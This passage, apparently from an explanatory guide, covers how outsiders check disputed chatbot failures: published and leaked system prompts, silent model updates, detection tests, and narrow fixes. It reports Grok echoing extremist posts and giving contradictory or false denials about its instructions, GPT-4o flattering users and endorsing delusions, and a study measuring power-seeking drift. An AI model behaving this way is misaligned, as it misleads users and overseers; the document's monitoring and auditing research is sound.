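| 12 July | xAI apologizes, names the instructions it blames and turns the public account back on. It also publishes a new line permitting politically incorrect answers |
| 15 July | xAI adds a line telling Grok not to base its opinions on those of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok |

While the public account was frozen, users could still talk to Grok in a private tab. A tester could have concluded that Grok was offline or that it was working, depending on which one they used.

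xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted in Wccftech's *Grok meltdown xAI apologizes after 16 hour rampage echoing extremist posts*. To find the cause, its engineers ran *ablations*, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see whether the behaviour goes away. They blamed three instructions. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and another to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

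If this explanation is right, the failure also depended on the conversation. An instruction to match the tone of a post is fairly harmless when the post is a question about football, but dangerous in a thread full of extremist remarks. Someone who copied only the final question into a new chat might have got an acceptable reply even during the 16 hours.

Musk gave a less reassuring account on the day of the apology. He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem by changing the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, 2025). The two statements are consistent if the old instructions triggered a tendency the model already had. The update would then explain why the replies began on 7 July, but not why the model could produce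 them.

### What published prompts prove

Of the eight companies in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), only Anthropic and xAI were publishing their system prompts in November 2025. Anthropic has published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024. xAI keeps its prompts on GitHub, which stores each edit with a date, so anyone can compare the text before and after a reported failure.

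Such a history can confirm what a company changed and when. In July 2025, xAI admitted that Grok 4 searched the web when asked for its surname and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme, and that it searched for the opinions of Musk or the company when asked what it thought about a topic. Willison (2025) found the edits meant to stop both behaviours and quoted the added lines. A tester who fails to reproduce either behaviour can therefore check whether the original report predates the edits.

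The published text may still differ from the text in use. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line xAI blamed for the July episode, about not being afraid to offend people, had never appeared in the published history. xAI was updating the repository by hand. An outsider comparing dates would have suspected the edits from the holiday weekend, and some users did. On 8 July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported complaints that linked Grok's political answers to the new published line about media bias. They may have been right, but the instructions that xAI blamed for the praise of Hitler were not public at the time.

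Published prompts can also leave out much of the text. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) collected 407 system prompts from 62 companies, most of them leaked or reconstructed by users. For five Claude models, the collection had both Anthropic's published prompt and a leaked one. The published versions averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215, mostly because the leaked texts contained long instructions for using tools. If a faulty search instruction caused the parent's overdose, the published prompt might not contain that instruction.

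The leaked texts may be incomplete or altered, but the comparison suggests several were largely genuine. For four of the five models, between 76% and 94% of the five-word sequences in the published prompt also appeared in the leaked one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure was only 38%.

Some changes in behaviour have no matching prompt edit. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that tests in April 2025 found Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. Grok 4 also looked up Musk's views without an official instruction to do so. xAI countered this with a prompt edit while it worked on a fix to the model, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). If the prompt has not changed, another part of the system may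 have, including the model's weights.

### How often do system prompts change?

Patsakis and colleagues measured how much Anthropic's published prompts, which carry reliable dates, changed between releases. Anthropic added or removed an average of 1,319 words per release in the prompts for its Sonnet models and 1,424 in those for its Opus models. These figures count a replaced word twice, once as a removal and once as an addition, but they are still large for prompts of about 3,000 words. The Sonnet prompts grew by an average of 362 words per release, and the Opus prompts by 585.

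A series of leaked Claude prompts appeared to change more than ten times as much at each step. Patsakis and colleagues warn against treating that series as a record of what Anthropic deployed, because a leak can be longer than the previous one just by being more complete. A tester who relies on leaked prompts can therefore blame a failure on an instruction that looks new but was only missing from the earlier leak.

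In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited prompts from 88 commercial products and found that the average length rose from about 9,000 characters in 2024 to over 30,000 in 2025. They took the prompts from public collections of leaked and disclosed texts. The products differed between the two years, so some of the increase may reflect the mix of products. Longer prompts give a provider more lines to edit and more places where an edit can have an unexpected effect.

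In a survey by Neumann and colleagues, most chatbot users wanted to be told about such edits. The 109 participants were first shown examples of real system prompts. Of these participants, 55% wanted information about the prompt whenever the system was updated. More broadly, 89% wanted some transparency and 79% some control, although only 8% wanted to edit the prompt freely. Most (73%) also accepted that publishing prompts creates security risks. The percentages may not hold for the general public, because the participants probably knew more about AI than most people do, and 44% used it at least daily. Still, update notices would help with disputed reports. If the chatbot had displayed "instructions changed on Tuesday", the three readers would have known that they were not repeating the parent's test.

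### When the website changed and the API did not

When a provider publishes no record of a change, an outsider may still detect one by repeatedly testing two access routes. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) did this with a pseudo-scientific claim about ethnicity. The claim starts from accepted biology about why animals help their relatives, then extends it to whole ethnic groups and treats migration as a threat to their genes. They asked models from four companies to rate the claim's scientific reliability from 0 to 100, replying with only a number. As a check, they submitted a statement of basic evolutionary theory and a discredited theory of inheritance. Every model rated both correctly.

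The researchers tested the models in four rounds between October 2025 and February 2026. For the API, a program sent each prompt 20 to 30 times at temperature 0. For the websites, the researchers typed the prompts by hand, using two accounts per model and a new chat for every attempt. The table shows Grok 4's results in the first two rounds.

| Round | Website: average score | Website: range | API: average score |
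|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October to 3 November 2025 | 33.2 | 10 to 92 | 24.8 |
| 8 to 11 November 2025 | 71.0 | 70 to 75 | 24.8 |

In the first round, two visitors to the website could have received opposite verdicts on the claim. Two weeks later, nearly every visitor would have read that the claim was fairly reliable, so a person who had published a score of 15 in October would have looked dishonest by mid-November.

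The API scores act as a control. If the researchers had changed their wording or scoring between rounds, or if xAI had retrained a model that served both the API and the website, both sets of scores should have shifted. Only the website's scores moved, so the cause was probably something that affected the website alone.

Scarso and colleagues describe this as a silent patch, and some indirect evidence suggests that the system prompt changed. On 7 November, the day before the second round began, Musk reposted a message that cited sources inside xAI about a prompt update. xAI published no documentation, and the researchers say they do not know why or how the website changed. The first two rounds were exploratory and had fewer runs than the later ones, and typing prompts by hand limits the number of attempts. Still, chance is unlikely to explain why scores that had ranged from 10 to 92 then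 ranged only from 70 to 75.

Their later results suggest a different cause. In late November, they tested Grok 4 Fast, a quicker model from the same family, through the API. It gave the claim 70 in all 20 runs, very close to the website's new scores. If xAI had started sending the website's free users to the Fast model, the scores would have changed in much the same way without any edit to the prompt. The unchanged API results fit either explanation, because a new prompt or new routing could affect only the website.

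By February 2026 the pattern had reversed. Grok 4.1 Fast still averaged 75 through the API, but on the website it answered 0 in 13 of 15 runs, and 40 and 42 in the other two. In one run it answered 40 and then added a 0. The website's slower reasoning modes never answered 0, so the researchers interpret the zeros as a malfunction. Someone using the website to confirm November's high scores would have failed, although the API still produced them.

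Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the claim in all 15 attempts on its website, but gave it a rating of 25 every time through the API. An instruction in the website's prompt could explain this, but refusals can also occur without one. GPT-5.1 Chat refused through the API in 6 of 20 attempts in November and 3 of 20 in February. In both model families, the next version the researchers tested through the same route no longer refused.

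### How to test an older instruction

The Claude refusals would be easy to investigate further, because Anthropic has published the website's system prompt for Opus 4.1. A tester could send that prompt through the API before the researchers' question and see whether the model starts to refuse. This is a *prompt-swap test*, which changes the system prompt but keeps the model and the question the same.

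The New York Times used this method to study Grok. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions through the API, adding the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. One question asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to choose with the prompt from 16 May 2025, but with the one from 6 July it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, changes to the prompt had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions. A version for businesses, which runs without those instructions, gave more neutral answers.

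The changes did not all go in the same direction. According to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, the first update after the July episode moved the answers markedly to the left, and xAI reversed this within days. Two people who examined Grok's politics a week apart could therefore have given different but accurate descriptions.

For a reported failure such as the fever-medicine overdose, the test has five steps:

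1. Find the published prompt that was current when the failure appeared, and the one in force now. Fill in placeholders such as the date.
2. Choose the snapshot that the reporter probably used, if it is still available.
3. Send the full reported conversation through the API with no system prompt, with the current one and with the older one. Keep the other settings the same.
4. Alternate between the conditions instead of finishing one before starting the next, so that a server fault does not affect only one of them.
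5. If the older prompt fails more often, remove its suspicious lines one at a time and repeat the test.

Suppose the older prompt contained the line about giving one figure and asking no questions, and the tester gets these invented results:

| System prompt | Tenfold overdoses in 200 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Current published prompt | 3 |
| Older published prompt | 26 |
| Older prompt without the line about asking no questions | 5 |

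The older prompt raises the failure rate from about 2% to 13%, and removing one line from it brings the rate back down. A gap this large would almost never arise by chance. The result makes the parent's report look much more credible and offers an explanation for the readers' correct answers. The parent's chatbot may still have used a different prompt, because the published text could have been out of date or incomplete.

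If the overdose appeared equally often in every condition, the published instructions would be an unlikely cause. If it appeared only with no system prompt, the published instructions might be preventing the fault for ordinary users while developers still encounter it. If it never appeared, the cause could still be an unpublished instruction or any other part of the chat product. Experiments by Wang, Baumann and colleagues suggest that adding a chatbot's prompt to an API does not fully reproduce the product.

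A tester who reports using no system prompt may also be mistaken. Future of Life Institute notes that xAI's repository includes prompts the company inserts before API requests to Grok models, so a developer who leaves the system prompt blank may still be testing the model with some of xAI's instructions.

### Why not ask the chatbot?

Users who suspect a hidden instruction often ask the chatbot whether it has one. The answer is weak evidence, because the model generates it the same way as any other text. It can include real instructions from the model's context, but it can also include plausible instructions that don't exist. If the provider has instructed the model to keep its instructions private, the answer can also be a false denial.

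In May 2025 Grok gave several explanations of its own behaviour. On Wednesday, CNBC asked whether someone had programmed it to discuss "white genocide", and it replied that it appeared to have been instructed to do so. It also cited X users and news outlets that had noticed the strange replies, so it may have based its answer on public speculation. On Thursday it denied having been programmed this way. When Straight Arrow News asked, Grok blamed a fault in its training data, which contradicted xAI's explanation (*Musk’s Grok giving unsolicited comments about ‘white genocide’ in South Africa*). Wednesday's answer was the closest to xAI's account, but nobody could have known that from the answers alone.

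Grok also supplied a supposed instruction to accept the narrative of white genocide as real and reflect it even in unrelated answers. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* quotes this text but warns that Grok is not a reliable source. The wording fits the replies that users saw, but it would fit just as well if the model had inferred it from descriptions of those replies.

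A prompt that a model prints can also be real but belong to another product. In July 2025, a user got Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, to print what looked like its system prompt. Willison noted that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search. Another user had received only a message that Grok was unable to show the prompt. This may have been a display error, though it looked like deliberate secrecy.

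Asking the model for its hidden instructions in several new conversations, with web search turned off, gives somewhat better evidence. Invented instructions should vary between attempts, so a long passage that the model repeats word for word probably has a real source, although that source could be its training data. The tester can then use the passage in a prompt-swap test. If it raises the failure rate, an instruction of that kind can cause the failure, even if the provider's wording was different.

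## Has the model behind the name changed, and can outsiders tell?

A prompt-swap test is informative only if the model has stayed the same, but a provider can replace a model without changing its name. If that happened between the parent's question and the readers' attempts, the readers tested a different model, and restoring the old instructions, memories and settings might not reproduce the overdose answer.

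### How a name moves to a new model

DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" first accepted requests in May 2024. When DeepSeek released V2.5 later that year, it kept the names "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-coder" so that existing programs would continue to work, and pointed both at the new model. Abraham and Bucknall count ten releases behind "deepseek-chat", about two months apart on average, so someone trying to reproduce a six-month-old report under that name would typically have been testing a model about three releases newer than the one in the report.

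Google similarly says that its auto-updated Gemini alias "always points to the latest stable model", and Groq automatically moves requests for some older Llama names to newer versions. Developers get improvements without rewriting their programs, but anyone trying to repeat an old result loses the model that produced it. Because DeepSeek published its releases, a tester who knows the date of a report can at least work out which version probably answered. That is much harder if the provider moves an alias without announcing it.

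### The dispute over whether GPT-4 got worse

In the first half of 2023, many ChatGPT users became convinced that GPT-4 was getting worse, and OpenAI denied it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 through the API. The experiment measured how much two releases under one product name can differ. It could not reveal a silent update, because each snapshot had its own identifier.

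The best-known result came from the first version of the paper, which tested whether GPT-4 could tell if each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested the same March and June snapshots of GPT-4 on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version almost always answered that the number was prime, and the June version almost always answered that it was composite. Narayanan and Kapoor interpreted this as a change only in which answer the model guessed, since they thought both versions were guessing.

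A model's *capability* is what it can do under some prompt, and its *behaviour* is what it does in response to a particular prompt. A model acquires its capabilities in a long and expensive first stage of training, which developers do not repeat for an update. Developers then regularly adjust its behaviour with cheaper training. A large change in behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a model has lost a capability.

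Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own, with these results:

| Measure on 1,000 numbers | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, told to think step by step | 84.0% correct | 51.1% correct |
| GPT-4, asked for the answer only | 59.6% correct | 51.0% correct |
| Average length of GPT-4's step-by-step answers | 638 characters | 4 characters |
| GPT-3.5, told to think step by step | 49.6% correct | 76.2% correct |

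The June version of GPT-4 had stopped following the instruction to think step by step. When asked whether a number was prime, it usually wrote only "No", which is right about half the time when half the numbers are composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction over the same three months.

These figures support the reply's main point about behaviour but weaken its claim that all the models were equally bad. Even if the March version got every prime right, a score of 84% means it also got at least 68% of the composites right. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed composites with factors below 30, leaving only hard ones. The later test included even numbers and multiples of five, which the March version could often recognize.

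A change in behaviour matters to someone checking a report, whether or not the model can still do the task. A user who complained in March that GPT-4 mistook composite numbers for primes would have been right, but a tester in June would have found the opposite error. AI as Normal Technology makes a related point about developers, whose programs can break when a model needs different prompting to do the same work.

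### Two changes that users noticed first

In April 2025, ChatGPT users began sharing conversations in which GPT-4o praised almost any idea. Some of the answers supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). The company published a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which makes it possible to work out what users were reaching on each day:

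| Date in 2025 | What "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT referred to |
|---|---|
| Before 24 April | The earlier model |
| 24 and 25 April | The earlier or the updated model, while OpenAI released the update |
| 26 April to late on 27 April | The updated model |
| Late on 27 April to 28 April | The updated model with a revised system prompt |
| 28 and 29 April | The updated or the earlier model, during a rollback of about 24 hours |
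| After the rollback | The earlier model |

A person who saw a flattering answer on 26 April and tried the prompt on 30 April would have reached the model from before the update, under the same product name. If they had tried it early on 28 April, they would have reached the updated model with instructions meant to suppress the fault.

OpenAI attributes the flattery to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Together, the changes weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery. This was the company's early assessment, and outsiders could not repeat the training to check it.

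Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company went ahead because its automated tests looked good and a small group of users had liked the new version. None of the tests it required before release checked for sycophancy. OpenAI also admitted that it had not proactively announced the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had too little information. Outsiders who saw the screenshots that weekend therefore had no notice to explain them.

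The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 took longer to resolve, because several changes overlapped. Anthropic began investigating in early March, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates:

| Change | In effect in 2026 | Conditions for encountering it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 at the default setting |
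| Fault that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6, in a session left idle for more than an hour |
| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered Claude's reasoning effort because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. It announced the change in a dialog inside the product, so it was not a silent update. Another change deleted Claude's record of why it had made earlier choices. The deletion was meant to happen once, to make an idle session cheaper to resume, but it continued on every later turn, so Claude carried on with the task without that record.

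The deletion fault occurred only in sessions that had sat idle for an hour and then continued, so a tester who opened a fresh session and typed the reported prompt could not have triggered it. Even a careful attempt could have failed between 11 and 15 April, when none of these changes was in effect in the current version.

The trained models had not changed, and the API was unaffected. Users who said Claude had become worse were right about the product, but someone who checked by sending prompts to Opus 4.6 through the API would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic's engineers did not detect the effect of the shorter answers until they ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. InfoQ (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff were using different builds of the program from those the public used.

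Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, published an analysis of 6,852 saved sessions containing 234,760 *tool calls*, or actions such as opening or editing a file. Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing files first, and its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the analysis, but InfoQ reports that the symptoms match closely. The saved sessions gave Laurenzo a record from before the changes, which most people who suspect a decline do not have. Laurenzo could use this record to show that Claude's behaviour had shifted, but needed Anthropic to explain the causes.

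### How much do providers disclose?

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard measures what outsiders can learn from public information. It has 29 questions for a company that runs its own models, such as whether a developer can choose a version that will not change. Nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8.

| Property | Providers out of nine |
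|---|---|
| Offer identifiers with a version or date | 9 |
| Keep public release notes | 8 |
| Publish numerical safety results | 7 |
| Document an identifier that a developer can fix to one snapshot | 5 |
| List which snapshot each alias currently points to | 2 |
| Let an outsider match a served model to its published safety evaluation | 0 |

Providers often answer criticism by citing their safety tests, so when a failure is reported, it matters whether outsiders can tell which model was tested. OpenAI's published tests of GPT-5 refer to "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while its API offers dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The documents do not link the two sets of names, so an outsider cannot tell which snapshot produced the published scores. Anthropic came closest to making this link, because it stated that it had tested the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, but some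 of its results were the highest across several internal versions.

A name in an API response is only the provider's statement about which model answered. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, offers stronger evidence by identifying each version with a code calculated from the version's contents. It also keeps old versions available, so a tester who records the code can later confirm that the files are identical. Other companies could do the same, although providers of closed models might object to the cost or to keeping so many versions running.

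One person assigned all the scores, and a second researcher checked whether the evidence supported them but did not score the companies independently. The Scorecard relies on public documents and ordinary API access, so a low score means poor disclosure, but it isn't evidence that a company changes its models more often. Abraham and Bucknall also found that six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so, which may discourage outsiders from checking for themselves.

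### How to detect an unannounced change

If the provider doesn't announce a change, an outsider can check for one by sending a fixed set of prompts, saving the answers, and sending the same prompts later under the same settings. Because answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, the outsider then needs a *two-sample test* to judge whether the two sets of answers differ by more than ordinary noise.

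Suppose a yes-or-no prompt gets "yes" in 40 of 50 attempts in March and in 25 of 50 in June. In a *permutation test*, the tester pools all 100 answers, then repeatedly shuffles them and splits them into two new groups of 50. If nothing had changed, the labels "March" and "June" would be arbitrary, and random splits would often produce a gap as large as the real one. Here, fewer than one split in 200 does. The test needs no theory about how the answers vary, but each attempt must be independent.

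The test needs a baseline from before the change. It also becomes expensive to run continuously on many models. One project ran standard tests on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Tracking probabilities instead of words

An API that returns the model's probabilities as well as its words gives a tester much more information per request. If the chance of a wrong dose rises from 5% to 10%, a single answer will probably look the same, but the reported probability doubles. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheap way to detect model changes, which sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens.

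These numbers fluctuate even when the model is unchanged, because of the rounding effects that come with batching. The method therefore collects many responses from each period and averages them. If *a* is the average logarithm for token *i* in each period and *n* is the number of tokens observed, the size of the change is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|a_i^{(1)} - a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

S is 0 when the averages are identical and 1 when a typical token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7. A permutation test shows whether noise could easily produce a value of S as large as the one observed.

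The researchers tried the method on 58 altered copies of each of five open models. Some copies had received just one extra training step on one example. The method scored an altered copy higher than an unaltered one about 92% of the time, compared with 88% for a test of 100 algebra questions. The gain in accuracy was small, but hourly monitoring for a year would have cost $332 with the algebra questions and 14 cents with the letter "x".

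They then checked 189 *endpoints*, each of which is one model as offered by one company, every hour for more than four months. They flagged a suspected change only when S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. Of the 37 suspected changes they found, 34 affected *open-weight* models, whose trained networks anyone can download, and none were at OpenAI.

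Even though an open model's files are public, a host can still alter the software or the numerical precision, or swap in another version. Roughly four in five of the endpoints ran open-weight models, so some of the imbalance reflects what the researchers tracked. The absence of alarms at OpenAI applies only to 19 endpoints in its API, not to ChatGPT.

Nobody has confirmed these 37 changes. The hosting companies Lambda and Nebius AI told the researchers they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. In one case the text of the tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, which probably reflects a superficial change in how the software splits text. That change was real, but it would be unlikely to explain a dangerous answer.

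### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, describes a method that needs only the ordinary answers. It looks for *border inputs*, prompts for which two candidates for the first token of the answer are almost equally likely.

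At low temperature, a tie is extremely sensitive to small changes in the model. Suppose an update raises one of two tied scores by just 0.01. By the softmax formula, the favoured token's probability becomes:

| Temperature | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.25% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 73% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 99.995% |

When a prompt leaves the top tokens nearly tied, a tester would need hundreds of thousands of answers to detect a small update at temperature 1, but only a handful at 0.001. With an ordinary prompt, where one token is far ahead, lowering the temperature makes the update harder to detect, because the model almost always picks the same token before and after it.

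The researchers find border inputs by sending many short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that get more than one answer. They save 50 answers to each of five such prompts, then check three new answers to each whenever they test for a change. They found at least one border input on more than three-quarters of the 131 endpoints they searched. The method cost about one-thirtieth as much as the best earlier method that used only text.

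In a trial on 53 endpoints over 23 days, it found eight changes that lasted at least four days. One of them matches an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, another hosting company. On 29 January 2026, Together began redirecting requests for "Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3" to a different model, "Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512". The old name appeared to refer to a fixed version, and a tester who relied on it would have attributed the new model's answers to the old one.

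This is unusually strong confirmation, but the explanation came from the changelog. The detector could show that the answers had changed around that date, but not identify the new model or distinguish a redirected name from a change of hardware.

### Measuring a change in harmful behaviour

A shift in the reply to the letter "x" does not show whether a model has become more dangerous. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures behaviour closer to what people report, including whether a model seeks power or resources for itself and whether it complies with harmful requests. A second model classifies the answers, and Kaplan compares how often they are acceptable before and after a change.

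Kaplan first checks how often the test reports a change when the model is the same. Each version answers every question twice, and the two sets of answers should differ only by chance. On questions about self-interest, the average difference across 40 versions and configurations was 0.6 percentage points, and two of the 40 comparisons gave a false alarm, as expected at the usual 5% threshold. Chen and colleagues had made a similar check on ChatGPT, and the same version gave different answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. Readers need such a figure to judge whether a reported change is large.

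Next, Kaplan trains two small open models on medical advice containing a growing share of subtly harmful answers, to create changes of known strength. With 30 questions, each in six wordings, the instrument could reliably detect a change of about 3 points on self-interest when the model answered acceptably about 95% of the time. For models with more varied behaviour, the change had to be about 6.5 to 11 points.

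Detecting a change in the rate of a rare failure takes far more data. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each version. Researchers who report no change should therefore state how large a change their test could have missed.

The reasoning setting also affected how much harmful behavior the test detected. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical answers, three-quarters of them harmful, then asked it 240 new medical questions. It gave harmful answers to 2% of the questions it answered with reasoning on, and 42% with reasoning off. A tester who used only the reasoning mode would have missed most of the harmful behavior. If a provider shortened the reasoning to save money, users could start to see failures even though nobody had altered the model.

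Kaplan deliberately induced these changes in two small models, so the figures do not show how often commercial updates have such effects. The instrument gives future work a standard that earlier studies lacked. One of those studies, by Kirgis and colleagues, found that ChatGPT-5's behaviour reversed within two months under the same API name.

### When a hidden prompt looks like a different model

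A test can correctly detect that a model's answers have changed and still lead a tester to conclude, wrongly, that the model was replaced. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed this in *AgentProv* with five small open models. They changed only the system prompt, keeping each model's weights and settings the same, and then ran tests meant to reveal whether a host has substituted another model. Because the models had not changed, every alarm about substitution was false.

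| Test | Single space as prompt | "You are a helpful assistant." | Customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens | All false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MET, which compares text character by character | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 67% |
| RUT, which checks how expected each token is | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 53% |
| AgentProv, which compares choices of tool | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 7% |

MET flagged three of the five models as changed after a single space was added. Such additions seem to be common on real services. On 44% of the 75 endpoints checked, the number of tokens billed did not match the number expected from the model's official format. Some of those hosts were adding hidden system prompts.

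AgentProv avoids most of these false alarms by ignoring the wording. It gives the model a task, such as sending an email, with several tools that would work equally well, and records which one the model picks. Models have stable preferences among such tools, and a short system prompt rarely changes them. With 20 tasks and 50 attempts at each, AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs of different models in the main test. It needs a trustworthy copy of the claimed model for comparison. Its false-alarm rate was tested in only 15 trials, which is too few for a precise estimate.

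AgentProv's advantage depends on what the tester wants to know. A customer checking whether a host has substituted a cheaper model should prefer a test that ignores system prompts. But a new system prompt could fully explain what the parent reported. In that case, MET would correctly detect a change in the system, though it would be wrong to conclude that the model had changed. AgentProv would probably have missed the change.

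### What an alarm adds to a disputed report

Suppose the parent received the overdose answer on 3 March, a public tracker recorded a change on 10 March, and the three readers tried the question on 12 March. The recorded change weakens the readers' case against the screenshot, because they may have tested a different system. But it does not confirm the screenshot, because these trackers respond to changes as small as one step of training. An update could change the reply to the prompt "x" while the model still gave the overdose answer 5% of the time.

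The lack of an alarm is also weak evidence that nothing changed. The trackers monitor APIs, but the parent used a chat product, and a provider can change one without changing the other. Because the trackers test only a few short prompts, they could miss a new filter that acts only on medical questions. They would also miss a change that took effect before tracking started.

An alarm gives a tester a reason to search the provider's release notes around that date, look for other complaints from the same week and ask the company a specific question. To learn whether the change affected the overdose, the tester still has to send the parent's conversation to the versions from before and after the change, or find answers that somebody saved at the time.

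## Was the fault repaired, or only the prompt that went viral?

The provider may also have made the 10 March change in response to the screenshot, since companies often act on failures that attract attention. If so, that fix may be why the three readers received the correct dose. It could cover every question of that kind, or only the one everybody was typing in. Repeating the parent's question would give the correct dose in both cases, so it can't show whether similar questions from other parents still get a wrong dose.

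### Five kinds of repair

The invented experiment with syrup and drops suggests that when a parent corrects the product, the model keeps calculating for the old one. If that is the fault, the provider could respond in several ways, listed here roughly from narrowest to broadest.

| Repair | What the provider does | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking an output | A filter stops any answer that contains the wrong dose | Error messages or answers that break off; other wordings get through; the API may be unaffected |
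| Switching a feature off for certain queries | The product gives no AI answer to that question | Nothing, or ordinary search results, where the answer used to be; reworded queries may still get an AI answer |
| Adding a line to the system prompt | A hidden instruction tells the model to recalculate | The failure returns through the API when a tester leaves the line out |
| Training on the known example | The model learns the right answer to the parent's conversation | The original passes on every route that uses the new snapshot, but new problems of the same kind fail |
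| Training on the whole class of fault | The model learns to recalculate after any correction | New problems improve too, while the older snapshot still fails on them |

A line in the system prompt can be broader than its place in the table suggests. It might mention only one medicine, but it might also tell the model to recheck every calculation.

### Blocked words

The best-known narrow repair predates chatbots and was made to an image recognition system. In 2015 Jacky Alciné, a software developer, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google stopped the app from using the label at all. An executive also promised "longer-term fixes", including better recognition of dark-skinned faces, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023).

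Eight years later, *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (The New York Times, 2023) tested the app with 44 images. The app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees, baboons, orangutans or monkeys, although the images included all of them. Another Google product, Lens, would not name a gorilla in a photograph but offered pictures of other gorillas as visual matches. This suggests that the software could recognize the animal and Google was suppressing the name.

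The original failure cannot recur while the label is turned off, so repeating Alciné's test in 2023 would not have shown whether the software still confused people with apes. A computer vision researcher told the newspaper that Google could probably tell them apart by then, but he was speculating.

ChatGPT had a similar block. In late November 2024, users noticed that it could not write the name "David Mayer". The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) describes how it would begin an answer, then delete the text and display an error message. Several other names had the same effect, including those of Australian mayor Brian Hood and American law professor Jonathan Turley. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reported that the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, so the cause was a filter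 in the chat product, not the model.

OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and the company lifted that block within about a week. The other names still stopped the chatbot, according to The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024).

At least one of these blocks probably began as a repair. ChatGPT had claimed that Hood went to prison for bribery, when he had actually exposed misconduct by others. Ars Technica reports that he threatened to sue, and that OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements. Anyone who tried to reproduce the claim in ChatGPT in late 2024 would have got an error message, whatever the model would otherwise have written. Asking through the API could have shown whether the model still produced the accusation.

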